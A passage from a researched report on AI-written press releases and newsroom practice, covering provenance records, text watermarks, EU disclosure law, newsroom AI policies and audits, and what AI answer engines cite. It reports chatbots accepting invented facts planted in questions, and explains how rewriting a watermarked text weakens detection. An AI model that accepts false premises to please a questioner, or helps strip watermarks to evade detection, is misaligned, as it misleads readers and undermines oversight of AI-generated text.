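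Reporters should ask for the original file rather than save a copy from social media. They should also find out whether their newsroom's systems remove provenance records. IPTC signs the images on its blog, so an editor can download ten of them, check that the records are valid, and send them through the newsroom's email and picture library. If the records are missing afterward, a "no record" result in that newsroom is meaningless.

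### Privacy, cost and unsigned files

One of critics' three main worries about provenance records is privacy. A record can include the place and time of a photograph, which could expose a photographer or a source. The specification allows later users to remove such details, but IPTC admits that few tools handle this well yet. It advises publishers to delete the existing record before publication and add a new one that contains only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects people, but it also deletes the evidence from the camera, so anyone who receives the file has to trust the publisher instead. A company's press office could also replace a record this way to hide something from reporters.

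Small organisations also worry about cost. A certificate for an identity assertion costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, according to IPTC, and connecting the signing system to a newsroom's software usually costs more. Ready-made products reduce the work, though IPTC knew of only one that fully supported its recommended approach. A local paper doesn't need a certificate to read other people's records. A tenants' group that sends a release is unlikely to buy one.

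IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that a file might not be trustworthy. It isn't enough yet because too few genuine files are signed. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine photos and ten fakes without records. If senders sign 5% of the genuine photos, 960 photos are unsigned and ten of those, or about 1%, are fake. That is almost the same as the rate among all the photos, so a missing record doesn't help identify fakes. If senders sign 95% of the genuine photos, only 60 photos are unsigned, and one in six of those is fake.

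Unsigned photos would then deserve a closer look, but 50 of the 60 would still be genuine, and many would come from people who can't afford to sign. Rejecting every unsigned photo would favour the richest senders, as does the rule of opening known senders' emails first.

### Watermarks in text

Some AI companies can also mark the words themselves. Google has built a text version of SynthID into Gemini. An LLM writes by choosing among likely next words, one at a time. In a simple version of the method, a secret rule divides the possible words into two halves at each step, and the model is slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice, but software that has the rule can check for the mark by counting the words from that half.

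A writer who doesn't know the rule will use preferred words about half the time. In a 500-word release, that is 250 words, give or take about 11. If the software counts 300, the text is almost certainly marked, because chance would produce a count that high in only about one in 200,000 releases. If a press officer then rewrites half of the release, the expected count falls to 275. About one unmarked release in 70 would score that high by chance, so an editor could no longer rely on the result.

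A watermark test looks for a mark added deliberately, so its false alarms are easier to calculate than those of an AI text detector, which looks for a typical AI style. But it finds only text from models that use the mark, and only someone with the secret rule can run it. It also works poorly on prices, names and approved quotations, because the model has little choice of words there.

### What European law requires

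Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark what those systems generate, including text, in a form that software can detect. The law firm Reed Smith reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline to 2 December 2026, so most releases now in a newsroom's inbox predate the requirement.

Since 2 August, organisations that use AI have had a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code gives practical steps for both duties and, according to IPTC, recommends using metadata and watermarks together. It is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become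 an important reference point for showing compliance.

Article 50 has a large exception for text. An organisation doesn't have to disclose AI use if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Most corporate releases probably meet that test. When Mark's agency sent a draft to the client for approval, somebody reviewed it and the client took responsibility for it. The wording doesn't require the reviewer to check facts, so a press officer who reads an AI draft for tone might satisfy it.

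Many releases may fall outside the duty. A company recalling a dangerous heater is informing the public about a matter of public interest, but one launching a £49 damp sensor may not be. It is also debatable whether a pitch to one journalist counts as published. Editors can therefore expect few labels, and can't assume an unlabelled release is free of AI text.

The same exception covers a newsroom that rewrites a release with an LLM, as long as an editor reviews the result and the publisher takes responsibility. A website that publishes AI rewrites automatically would have a harder time claiming it. If a reporter quotes a release that the company wrote with AI, the newsroom hasn't used an AI system, so the duty to disclose probably stays with the company.

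Human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. If Tarnfold used AI to show its chief executive, Helen Marsh, visiting a real block of flats, it would have to say so even if she had approved the picture. Tarnfold is in Leeds, but the Act also applies to organisations outside the EU when people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. A reporter in Dublin who received the picture could reasonably ask Tarnfold whether AI had made it, and would need to, because the label may be missing.

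## Setting newsroom rules on AI and seeing whether they are followed

European law lets a publisher run AI-written text without a label if somebody has reviewed it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. Each newsroom has to decide for itself what a review involves, whether reporters may use AI to turn a press release into a story, and what to do about releases that already contain AI text. Whatever it decides, it is responsible for what it publishes, including false figures that came from a chatbot or from a press officer who used one. In Britain, Steigenberger writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, the Editors' Code enforced by the press regulator IPSO applies to all published content, whatever tools went into it.

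### What five newsrooms allow

The table compares a news agency, a public broadcaster, a national newspaper, a chain-owned local news site, and an independent outlet that bans AI.

| Newsroom | What staff may do with AI | What counts as review | What readers learn | Material from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press (AP) | Early research, translation, transcription, summaries, headlines, language help | A journalist reviews every output | Which illustrations AI made | Journalists should take care that it contains no AI content (2023 rule) |
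| BBC | Uses that meet its editorial standards | Human oversight and editorial approval | A label where people might otherwise feel misled | Independent producers must discuss AI when the BBC commissions them |
| *Financial Times* | No article text, with rare exceptions | Approval of each exception | A note on a column that broke the rule | The ban covers guest columnists |
| Cleveland.com | Finding stories, correcting grammar, drafting whole stories | An editor and the reporter both read the draft | A shared byline if the reporter did very little | Press releases go into the drafting tool |
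| Crikey | Nothing in its articles | The ban leaves nothing to review | Editors remove articles that break the ban | The ban covers outside contributors |

AP has loosened its AI rules since 2023. In August of that year, it barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools to create publishable content and told them to treat the tools' output as unvetted source material, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. The July 2026 version lets staff use AI for headlines and story summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). People must still do the original reporting, source verification and fact-checking.

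The phrase "unvetted source material" is useful for handling press releases because it describes them as well as it does a chatbot's answers. The instruction to keep AI content out of incoming material is now impractical. By Aerts's count, a reporter who followed it strictly would have to discard nearly half the releases on PR Newswire.

The BBC has the broadest wording on outside material. Its AI principles make it accountable for its use of content that others supply with the help of AI, which taken literally includes press releases. Its procedure is narrower. The trade magazine Broadcast reports that independent producers who want to use AI must raise it during commissioning, and that a senior editorial figure must answer for its use. Newsrooms don't commission press releases, so they have no equivalent point at which to ask about AI. According to IBC, the BBC executive Rhodri Talfan Davies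 gave two examples of AI uses that need a label: swapping a contributor's face to keep them anonymous, and live text commentaries.

The *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* came to opposite conclusions about AI use in guest columns in August 2026, Tobitt reports. The FT added a note to a column by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, saying that he had broken its code by using AI to condense a longer draft about tariffs. Less than two weeks later, the *Journal* stood by a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, asked whether the piece reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. Gigot's test suits press releases better than the FT's rule, because quotations in releases are usually ghostwritten.

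The *Guardian* takes a middle position. Its editorial code, amended in March 2026, requires human oversight, openness with readers and a senior editor's approval for significant uses of AI, according to Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI*.

Crikey, an Australian news site, announced a ban on machine-written articles in 2024, calling them "unhuman slop" (UTS, 2024). The student-run Stanford Daily has gone further. Its *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids AI in drafting and editing, including tools like Grammarly, but allows it as a search engine. Under the policy, submitting AI text to editors without disclosing it is plagiarism.

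The outsiders these policies cover are mostly people who write for the outlet. Coda Story's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) covers staff, contractors and editorial contributors, and the *New York Times* tells freelancers not to submit anything that AI has generated, modified or enhanced. A press officer has no contract with the newsroom and has probably never seen its policy.

### How common written rules are

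CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of 30 research articles by a group of academics and journalists, concludes that not all newsrooms have formal rules yet. As quoted in MediaPost's *AI Basic Training* (2026), the review also finds that few guidelines turn their priorities into concrete steps or set out clear ways to oversee them. Research lags behind newsroom practice, so some newsrooms may have improved their policies since.

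Small outlets often lack the time to write an AI policy. Sahan Journal, a non-profit newsroom, spent about two months researching, drafting and approving its policy, according to American Journalism Project's *Developing an AI usage policy in your news organization*. Robert Moore, who runs El Paso Matters, attributed its lack of progress to limited time and staff capacity, with one reporter on parental leave.

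Detailed rules also go out of date. Bauder (2023) reported that when AP published its first rules, one of its executives expected to update them every three months. The Tyee's *AI Policy* (2026) sticks to principles for this reason, and Coda Story reviews its policy every six months. A newsroom could do both by keeping its principles on one page and a dated list of approved tools on another. Rules for press releases belong with the principles, since attributing a claim and ringing the source don't depend on which AI model is current.

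### Turning a release into a story with AI

Cleveland.com, the website of the *Plain Dealer*, has explained its use of AI in more detail than most. It belongs to the Advance Local chain. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired Joshua Newman to run an "AI rewrite desk", named after the newsroom job of taking reporters' notes over the phone and turning them into prose. Business Report (2026) and CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describe the steps:

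1. A reporter sends the desk notes, a meeting transcript or a press release.
2. Newman has Advance Local's in-house version of ChatGPT draft a story from it.
3. Newman checks and edits the draft.
4. The reporter reads it before publication.

Most of the stories are brief items from Cleveland's suburbs. They carry only the reporter's byline, unless the reporter did little more than forward a release, when the byline is shared with the "Advance Local Express Desk". Quinn told CJR that AI is a tool like Microsoft Excel, and that nobody discloses the use of Excel. Unlike Excel, though, AI can make up quotations. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, said the AI was most likely to get quotations wrong, but that no errors had reached publication.

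Atassi also said that reporters were writing as many stories as before and had gained an extra day a week for reporting. That would make them 1.25 times as fast, which is plausible because it is within the range that experts achieved with GPT-5 on OpenAI's GDPval tasks. But the estimate comes from the person in charge and leaves out Newman's time. If Newman works five days a week on the desk, the desk has to save a day each for more than five reporters before the newsroom gains any time.

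An earlier experiment at Cleveland.com backfired when AI tools that found stories and helped with first drafts turned up more material than expected, and reporters ended up typing more than ever. For a small newsroom planning its time, such a tool adds pitches to the inbox.

The two checks can miss the main problem in a story that starts as a release. Suppose a reporter forwards the release about Tarnfold's damp sensor and the AI turns it into a neat 150-word story. Newman and the reporter each compare the draft with the release and find that every name and number matches. The story still accuses landlords based on a pop-up survey on the company's own website. Comparing the draft with the release only catches what the AI made up, so the reporter needs a phone call or a record to catch anything the company made up.

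Many journalists objected to the desk. Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, wrote that an editor who encouraged "removing writing from reporters' workloads" should resign, and the American Press Institute complained that Quinn hadn't explained how AI improved the journalism. Business Report describes anxiety among the paper's own staff. Quinn says the aim isn't to cut jobs. Gina Chua of the City University of New York told CJR that AI could plausibly write simple stories, especially if a person reads them before publication. Chua's argument is strongest for routine notices that a newsroom would otherwise copy from a release with little change.

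In September 2026 one of the paper's reporters, Kaitlin Durbin, found her byline on a story that had run while she was on her honeymoon. She wrote on X that she hadn't written or reviewed a word of it. The site changed the byline to the Express Desk and said somebody had added her name by mistake. It is unclear whether another reporter had reviewed the story.

The British publisher Reach has also used an AI tool, Gutenbot, to rewrite police press releases and agency copy, according to Press Gazette. McClatchy's "Content Scaling Agent" turns its reporters' stories into new versions for different audiences. In April 2026 it produced a *Sacramento Bee* article that mixed up the experiences of women who had accused the politician Eric Swalwell of sexual assault. The reporters on the original story had reviewed the article, as McClatchy requires, but missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous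 AI* (2026). CJR suggests that the review had become extra work in which reporters look for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

### An early view from chatbot logs

In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied what journalists typed into chatbots. They used WildChat, a public collection of 650,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who had free access to the models. While examining conversations that contained several kinds of personal information, they noticed that some users were writing news. They traced these users to a local outlet in southern California and another in a small Mediterranean country, searched the collection for related place names, and looked for the resulting articles on the outlets' websites.

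The researchers matched the conversations to 111 published articles. The journalists had pasted in 182 pieces of source material, including 34 press releases and 33 news stories from other organisations. The actual number of releases may be higher, because the researchers counted a text as a release only when they found the same words online. One user asked for a new version of another outlet's story and added, "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them".

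Brigham and colleagues measured how much of each AI draft the journalists kept, in the same order, in the published article. The median was 0.62, or about 186 words of a 300-word draft. At the Californian outlet, 48 of 79 articles appeared the day after the chatbot session, and at the other, 19 of 32 appeared the same day.

Brigham and colleagues take this as a sign of limited human oversight. But they measured editing, and a reporter who called everyone in the story and found no errors would also have left the draft unchanged. The two outlets studied can't represent the whole trade, and their staff had chosen a free service that published their conversations. One staff member had pasted in a WhatsApp exchange containing a source's phone number and details about the health of the source's children. A newsroom should therefore tell staff which tools they may use for unpublished material, including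 press releases sent early under embargo.

### How much AI text newspapers publish

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, cited earlier for its comparison of Pangram and GPTZero, is a far larger study. It ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, or 9.1% in total.

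The share of articles that used AI was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. These figures pool all the articles in each group, so papers with more articles count for more. Much of the gap comes from a minority of small papers that use AI heavily. The share was 2.9% at the typical small paper and 1.8% at the typical large one. The chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media were both above 15%, and Hearst was below 1%. Advance, which owns Cleveland.com, used AI in 81% of its weather reports.

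Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a second estimate of the trend in *Echoes of Automation*. They ran three detectors on about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article only if two of them labelled it AI. Fully AI-written articles became about ten times as common at local outlets after ChatGPT appeared, but the starting level was close to zero, so a few articles could change that multiple a lot.

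Readers rarely learned that an article contained AI text. The researchers checked 200 such articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the papers, though some of these may have had an internal one. Of the other 14, 12 allowed AI under conditions and two banned it.

Two papers with a ban had published an article that Pangram flagged, but that doesn't prove anybody broke the rules. Pangram had flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 170 of the 186,507 articles, or 1% of all those it flagged.

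Some AI text gets into newspapers through quotations. The researchers ran the detector Pangram separately on long quotations and found 1,376 articles with at least one that looked AI-written. Pangram had labelled 973 of those articles as human-written overall. The *Calexico Chronicle*, for example, ran a human-written story about a grant for greener school grounds with an AI-written quotation that the source had probably supplied. A reporter who pastes in a chief executive's remarks from a press release can bring in AI text the same way, and a policy that covers only the reporter's own use of AI won't prevent it.

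The researchers read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and in five of the others. One AI-labelled article, about the *Advocate-Messenger*'s own history, gave the paper's print schedule as five days a week instead of two. Another, a *Suncoast News* report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, contained quotations that don't match the transcript.

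With samples this small, the true ratio could be from about three to twenty, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. The cause is less clear, because the papers that use AI most may also have the fewest editors, who would miss more mistakes in anyone's copy. The researchers don't say whether the readers knew each article's label. Readers who did might have looked harder at the AI articles. The comparison also left out mixed articles, so the 41% applies to the 5.2%, not the full 9.1%.

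Some of the authors work for Pangram Labs, including Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who wrote the technical report on its detector. The company benefits from a finding that AI text is common, seldom disclosed and often wrong. The total of 9.1% still looks sound, because at the rates in the comparison with GPTZero, and if mixed articles gave similar results, GPTZero would also have flagged about 9% of the whole collection, though not always the same articles.

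The result on errors lacks comparable support, because the same team chose, read and judged the articles. The researchers have promised to keep updating a public dashboard, and a newer version of Pangram gave the same labels to the articles they link to as examples. The share today is probably higher than 9.1%, because Cleveland.com and others have started drafting whole stories with AI since that summer.

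### Three rules that existed and failed

Press Gazette's tracker of AI mistakes includes many newsrooms that already had a rule on AI. The rule failed for a different reason in each of these three newsrooms.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. The list came in a supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. King Features told the newspaper that it had a strict policy against creating content with AI, and that a freelancer had used AI without telling the company. The *Sun-Times* admitted that no editor had read the supplement before it was printed. Only King Features' policy protected readers, and nobody was checking whether the company enforced it. The newspaper now requires outside content to meet its own standards and labels it as outside content.

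**Ars Technica, March 2026.** The technology site allowed AI-generated material only as a labelled demonstration. Its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, was working while ill and wanted to pull quotations from a software engineer's blog post for a set of notes. One AI tool refused to process the post, so he pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why. A paraphrase ended up as a quotation in the notes and then in the article. The rule covered what the site published, and Edwards hadn't asked the tool to write anything for publication. The site fired him. Its new rule forbids using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything that a story then attributes to a named source, which would also apply to material from a press release.

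Crikey told a contributor about its ban on AI too late. In March 2026 the AI researcher Toby Walsh complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of an article by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasing. The *Contributor standard terms* of Crikey's publisher, Private Media, refer writers to the site's editorial guidelines, but the editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that nobody had sent Tarnawsky a link to the guidelines before she submitted the article. Crikey took down four of her articles.

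Companies that send press releases are in the same position as Tarnawsky, and there are far more of them. A rule for them has to be short and public, and the newsroom must be able to apply it even if the sender never reads it.

### Clauses for incoming press material

A small newsroom could add this to its policy:

> Anyone who sends us a release or a comment must be able to tell us who approved each quotation and where each figure comes from. We don't reject material because AI helped to write it, but we stop using senders who give us false answers. We tell readers when a story is based on a release, and we keep the release with the story. We put a reporter's name only on a story that the reporter has read and approved. Before publication, somebody who didn't produce the draft compares its names, figures and quotations with the release. The reporter separately notes who confirmed the main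 claim, and how. If we change a fact after publication, we tell readers, whether a person or software caused the mistake.

The first clause leaves out whether the sender used AI, because knowing that reveals little about accuracy. A tenants' group can explain where a figure came from as easily as a property developer can. A sender might lie about who approved a quotation, but the reporter can check by ringing that person. The policy for contributors can be stricter, and the newspaper study suggests asking guest writers to declare their AI use when they submit an article.

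Saying that a story comes from a release takes a few words and tells readers whose claim they are reading. Keeping the release also matters inside the newsroom, because software may later fail to match an AI rewrite to its original. The sentence about bylines would have kept Durbin's name off the story in Cleveland.

The second check involves comparing the draft with the release and confirming the claims, two jobs that many policies combine under "human review". The comparison takes perhaps five minutes for a short draft. The small newsroom with five stories and 300 minutes of checking a week would then have 55 minutes a story to confirm claims. A one-person newsroom can't have a second reader, but it can stop using AI to draft stories about health, money or accusations.

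Material from regular senders needs the same checks. The *Port St Joe Star* in Florida ran an opinion column about the war with Iran from PeaceVoice, a small think tank. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, didn't verify the author because PeaceVoice often sends the paper material. OpenAI has since linked the byline to an operation in Iran that used ChatGPT to polish articles and placed almost 100 of them.

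The clause on corrections addresses the *Sacramento Bee* case, in which somebody removed the faulty sentence but the paper published no correction. CJR describes this as an apparent breach of McClatchy's own policy. McClatchy said an editor had found the sentence unclear. Editors will often be tempted to call a mistake unclear, so it's safer to base the rule on whether a fact changed. The newsroom's log can record whether the sender, the AI tool or the reporter introduced the error. Readers need only the right fact and a note that the old one was wrong.

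### Checking whether staff follow the rules

An editor can't tell from an AI policy alone whether reporters follow it on deadline. Four checks can give a reasonable idea, and a small newsroom could run them once a quarter.

The simplest check is to take a random sample of stories based on releases and look for the evidence the policy requires: the saved release, the attribution, the name of the second reader and a note of the call. If all 20 stories in a sample have everything, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If all 60 in a larger sample do, it is probably below 5%. The editor should also ring two or three of the people named in the notes, since a reporter can write down a call that never took place.

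The editor can then compare reporters' logs of AI use with a detector's results. Suppose the newsroom published 500 stories in the quarter and reporters logged AI drafting for 30. Pangram flags 45 stories, and 25 of those are in the log. The detector therefore caught 25 of the 30 logged cases, or 83%. If it catches unlogged cases equally often, the 20 flagged stories that nobody logged suggest about 24 unlogged AI drafts in all. Reporters would then have failed to log about 24 of 54 AI-drafted stories, or 44%.

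People who hide their AI use probably edit the text more, so the real number may be higher. But a flagged story might contain long passages from a release, so the editor should remove those and run the detector again before speaking to anyone. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 500 stories should produce fewer than one false flag. So 20 unlogged stories are good evidence about the newsroom as a whole, but only a reason to ask questions about any one reporter.

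The editor can also test whether reviewers read closely. Over the quarter, the editor changes one figure or name in each of ten drafts before the second reader gets them, keeps a list, and restores the correct text before publication. If the readers miss three of the ten changes, the second check isn't working well. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. The *Sacramento Bee* reporters missed a mistake in an account of their own story, and reporters who have seen 50 clean drafts in a row may well start to check less, as the AI reviewer did in Lijo's experiment.

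Someone can find silent corrections by saving copies of 20 stories an hour after publication and comparing them with the live versions a month later. Any fact changed without a note breaks the rule. A serious error in one story justifies checking others. Tobitt reports that the technology site CNET reviewed all 77 of its AI-written finance articles after factual errors came to light in one of them in early 2023, and corrected 41. Most of the corrections were minor, such as an incomplete company name, and editors had read all of the articles before publication.

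## Judging the effects on what the public learns

A newsroom's rules protect readers only when a story passes through the newsroom. Company statements can reach the public unchecked by three main routes. The oldest is the copied story. About a fifth of the British press stories in the Cardiff study came wholly or mostly from PR material. A news site may also publish a company's article whole, because a syndicator supplies it or somebody has paid for the space. The newest route is the AI answer engine, a chatbot or search feature that answers questions in its own words. It can pass on the contents of a newswire release to someone who never sees the original.

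### How a company's study became local news

Pangram's count of AI text in press releases took the second route. On 15 September 2026 KESQ, a television station in Palm Springs, California, published the count on its website in Stacker's *In June, nearly 50% of press releases were written with AI* (2026). Seven weeks later The Media Copilot, a newsletter about AI and the media, ran the same article by Aerts. A second Pangram article, about AI-written pitches, appeared in late September on the websites of KESQ and Y100, a country music station in San Antonio.

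| Site | Date | Subject | Author given | Other clues to its origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KESQ | 15 September | Releases | "Stacker" | "stacker-ai" in the web address |
| Y100 | 28 September | Pitches | Max Spero and Annamieka Aerts, "for Pangram Labs" | Filed under "News" |
| KESQ | 29 September | Pitches | "Stacker" | "stacker-ai" in the web address |
| The Media Copilot | 5 November | Releases | Annamieka Aerts, "for Pangram Labs" | Headline begins "Report:" |

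An attentive reader can tell from "for Pangram Labs" that the company wrote the article. "Stacker" is less helpful, because few viewers of a local station will know that it distributes companies' articles to news sites. The text refers to Pangram in the third person, as a press release would, so it reads like a reporter's account of someone else's research.

Stacker (2026) bars AI-written submissions, and its executive editor writes that staff check where data comes from and delete any figure without a source link. That is more checking than a newswire does. But a link only shows where a figure came from, and here the source was Pangram. Stacker also uses Pangram's detector to screen the articles it receives, so it was poorly placed to question the detector's results. According to an older page on Stacker's site, companies fund some of its stories, and the income helps it keep offering its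 newswire to local newsrooms. It is unclear whether Pangram paid for these two stories.

Pangram's article on pitches reports that the company flagged 21% of nearly 1.4 million pitches on HARO and two related services as fully AI-generated. Under a headline about how journalists feel, it also reports that 35% of more than 2,500 journalists chose not to receive such pitches. The filter is off by default, so the other 65% may like AI pitches or may never have opened the settings. A reporter could have asked which was true and pointed out that the company that runs HARO is a Pangram customer.

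Other sites label company material more plainly. *Fortune* publishes EZ Newswire's *Press Releases* as sponsored content, with the line "The Fortune staff was not involved in producing this content." The Australian agency AAP adds a similar notice. Readers of these pages can see who wrote the text, but the label isn't carried over when a person or software copies a figure from the page.

### What AI answer engines cite

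Researchers have counted the links in AI answers, and the results depend heavily on the questions asked. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) covers elections, while *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) covers 366,000 citations on subjects from diets to song lyrics. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) examines engines such as DeepSeek. *User First Intelligence* (2026) uses data on Google's AI answers about eleven business sectors. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) covers answers about 66 brands, mostly from northern and central Europe.

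| Study | Share of citations going to news | Share going to company sites |
|---|---|---|
| *VoteGEO-Bench* | 46–61%, including paid coverage | – |
| *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* | 29% | 13% |
| *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* | 9% | – |
| *User First Intelligence* | About 1% | 8–12%, counting only the sector's selected companies |
| Żatuchin | Under 1%, counting only leading outlets | 18%, counting only sites linked to the brand in question |

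An AI answer about an election will probably draw on journalism, but one about which damp sensor to buy probably won't. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that about 78% of the citations in answers about brands went to corporate pages. Most of those pages belonged to other companies in the same line of business, so readers of such answers are comparing one seller's account with another's.

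The citation counts that list press releases separately come mainly from the PR trade. Search Engine Journal reports that the PR software firm BuzzStream analysed 4 million AI citations. Newswires received 0.21% of them, and releases republished on other sites received 0.04%, so about one citation in 400 went to a recognisable press release. BuzzStream had little to gain from such a low figure, which makes the figure more credible than most.

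Everything-PR's *Press Release Retrieval Study 2026* (2026), by contrast, found that 47 of 250 newswire releases (19%) were cited by at least one engine within 90 days. The two results are compatible, because a release can be cited once among thousands of citations to other pages. A release is most likely to be useful to an engine when nobody else has written about the subject, and the engine's answer may then come entirely from the release.

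PR Newswire, which sells tools to help releases appear in AI answers, claims to generate twice as many AI mentions as its competitors, and its president has called releases "heavily cited" by LLMs. Even at twice its competitors' number, its share of AI mentions may still be very small. Strle, in *AI Press Releases*, reports for the Canadian newswire TMX Newsfile that OpenAI and Microsoft account for more than half of the AI activity on its releases. That figure measures which companies' software visits the site, not how often a release affects an answer.

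Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026) puts the share of citations going to "earned media" at 84%, though journalism makes up only 27%. Muck Rack counts company blogs as earned unless they belong to the company in the question. Żatuchin found that a similar share, 82%, went to pages outside the brands' own sites, but warns against treating this as earned media because it includes everything from Wikipedia to unclassified web pages.

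All these counts could understate the influence of releases. An engine may use a page without citing it, or a model may have learned a claim in training. BuzzStream also acknowledges that some sites repost releases without labelling them. If an engine cited KESQ's copy of the Pangram study, a program that sorts links by website would probably count the citation as local television news.

### Writing releases for the engines

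Marketers call the effort to appear in AI answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Typical advice is to use consistent formatting, put a short summary at the top and add data that lets software identify who issued the text. But *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most such methods had no effect or did harm.

Some of the advice would also help readers. In CommPRO's *Writing for Humans, Algorithms, and LLMs at the Same Time*, the consultant Eric Schwartzman warns about "floating claims", statements that lose their source when software extracts them from a document. A journalist reading a release knows that every sentence is the company's, but an LLM that reuses one sentence may present it as established fact.

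The invented Tarnfold release introduced its 68% figure with the words "New research shows". Someone who asks a chatbot how common mould is in rented homes might get that figure, attributed only to "research". Schwartzman recommends naming the source in the same sentence as the claim. The release could read, "In a survey by Tarnfold, 68% of UK tenants said they had lived with mould that their landlord refused to treat." A reader would then know to be careful, but still wouldn't know how Tarnfold had found the people it asked.

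Schwartzman doesn't measure how often engines drop attributions or whether the remedy works. Reporters usually dropped the caveats in university releases, which is a discouraging precedent. Schwartzman also advises replacing quotations such as "We're thrilled to announce" with ones that explain what a product does. Reporters have wanted such quotations for decades, so they may benefit from GEO even if the engines ignore them.

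### Whether false claims spread further

The most direct evidence that unchecked claims spread comes from the Cardiff health studies, which predate ChatGPT. In those studies, when a press release overstated a causal link, news stories usually repeated the overstatement. The later newspaper audit counted errors in AI-written articles but didn't trace them to press releases.

Answer engines could spread a false claim further, especially if the person asking already believes it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting. Four answered more than 90% correctly, though the chatbots did worse when they had to answer in their own words. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the weakest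 model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Someone who had seen the forged Walmart release might ask a similar question, such as when Walmart would start taking Litecoin.

Newer models have replaced most of the six models, and the same study also provides the best reason to worry less. More than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong page or none at all, and a chatbot that found the right page almost always extracted the right answer. A chatbot with access to good reporting is therefore a fairly reliable guide to it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* also found that engines seldom cite news outlets with low credibility ratings. The problem remains for subjects where the company's page is the only one.

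AI search engines also cite many AI-written pages. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram's detector on 19,154 pages that four engines had cited in answers about politics, health and the environment. The detector classified about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. They didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so the result indicates how much AI text reaches readers indirectly, but not how much of it is false.

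False claims probably do the most damage where no reporter is left to contradict them. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, found that American local governments paid 5 to 11 basis points more to borrow after a local newspaper closed, probably because lenders expect worse management when nobody is watching. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so ten of them on a $20 million loan cost $20,000 a year. The closures came before LLMs, so AI can't have caused the effect. In such places, a council's press releases probably also go unchallenged, and chatbots asked about the council probably have little other information to draw on, but the study didn't measure either.

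### Whether well-funded voices gain

In the Cardiff data, business supplied far more PR material than any citizens' group, and AI answers may add to that advantage. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compares Google's ordinary search results with AI engines. Social and community sites, such as Reddit, made up 34% of Google's sources, but 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Independent media and review sites made up most of the difference. Compared with Google, these models would make a tenants' group that posts on a forum harder to find and a company with a good website and some press coverage easier to find.

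*Synthetic Sources?* gives weaker support for the same conclusion, with Reddit and YouTube among the 25 most-cited sites. Press Ranger and OtterlyAI (2026) claim that publishers with OpenAI licensing deals receive 48% more citations in ChatGPT. Both companies sell publicity services, and OpenAI may have signed deals with publishers that were already the most widely read. If the deals do increase citations, they favour outlets large enough to negotiate one.

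The best counterargument is that AI has cut the cost of writing most for those who couldn't afford a press officer. Aerts found AI text in 44% of releases from financial technology firms, many of them tiny, and in 25% of those from banks and investment funds. *VoteGEO-Bench* also shows that engines often cite sources that are cheap to publish on, such as candidates' own websites and open platforms. The researchers present this as a danger because interested parties can easily change those pages, but it also gives unknown candidates a chance to appear in the engines' answers.

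Cheaper writing doesn't necessarily bring small firms more coverage. A small firm that drafts a release for almost nothing may still have to pay a newswire to distribute it, and a large firm can use the same LLM to write fifty versions. Nobody appears to have compared the share of coverage that small and large organisations received before and after LLMs, so claims that the gap between them has widened or narrowed are inferences.

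### Whether news grows more alike

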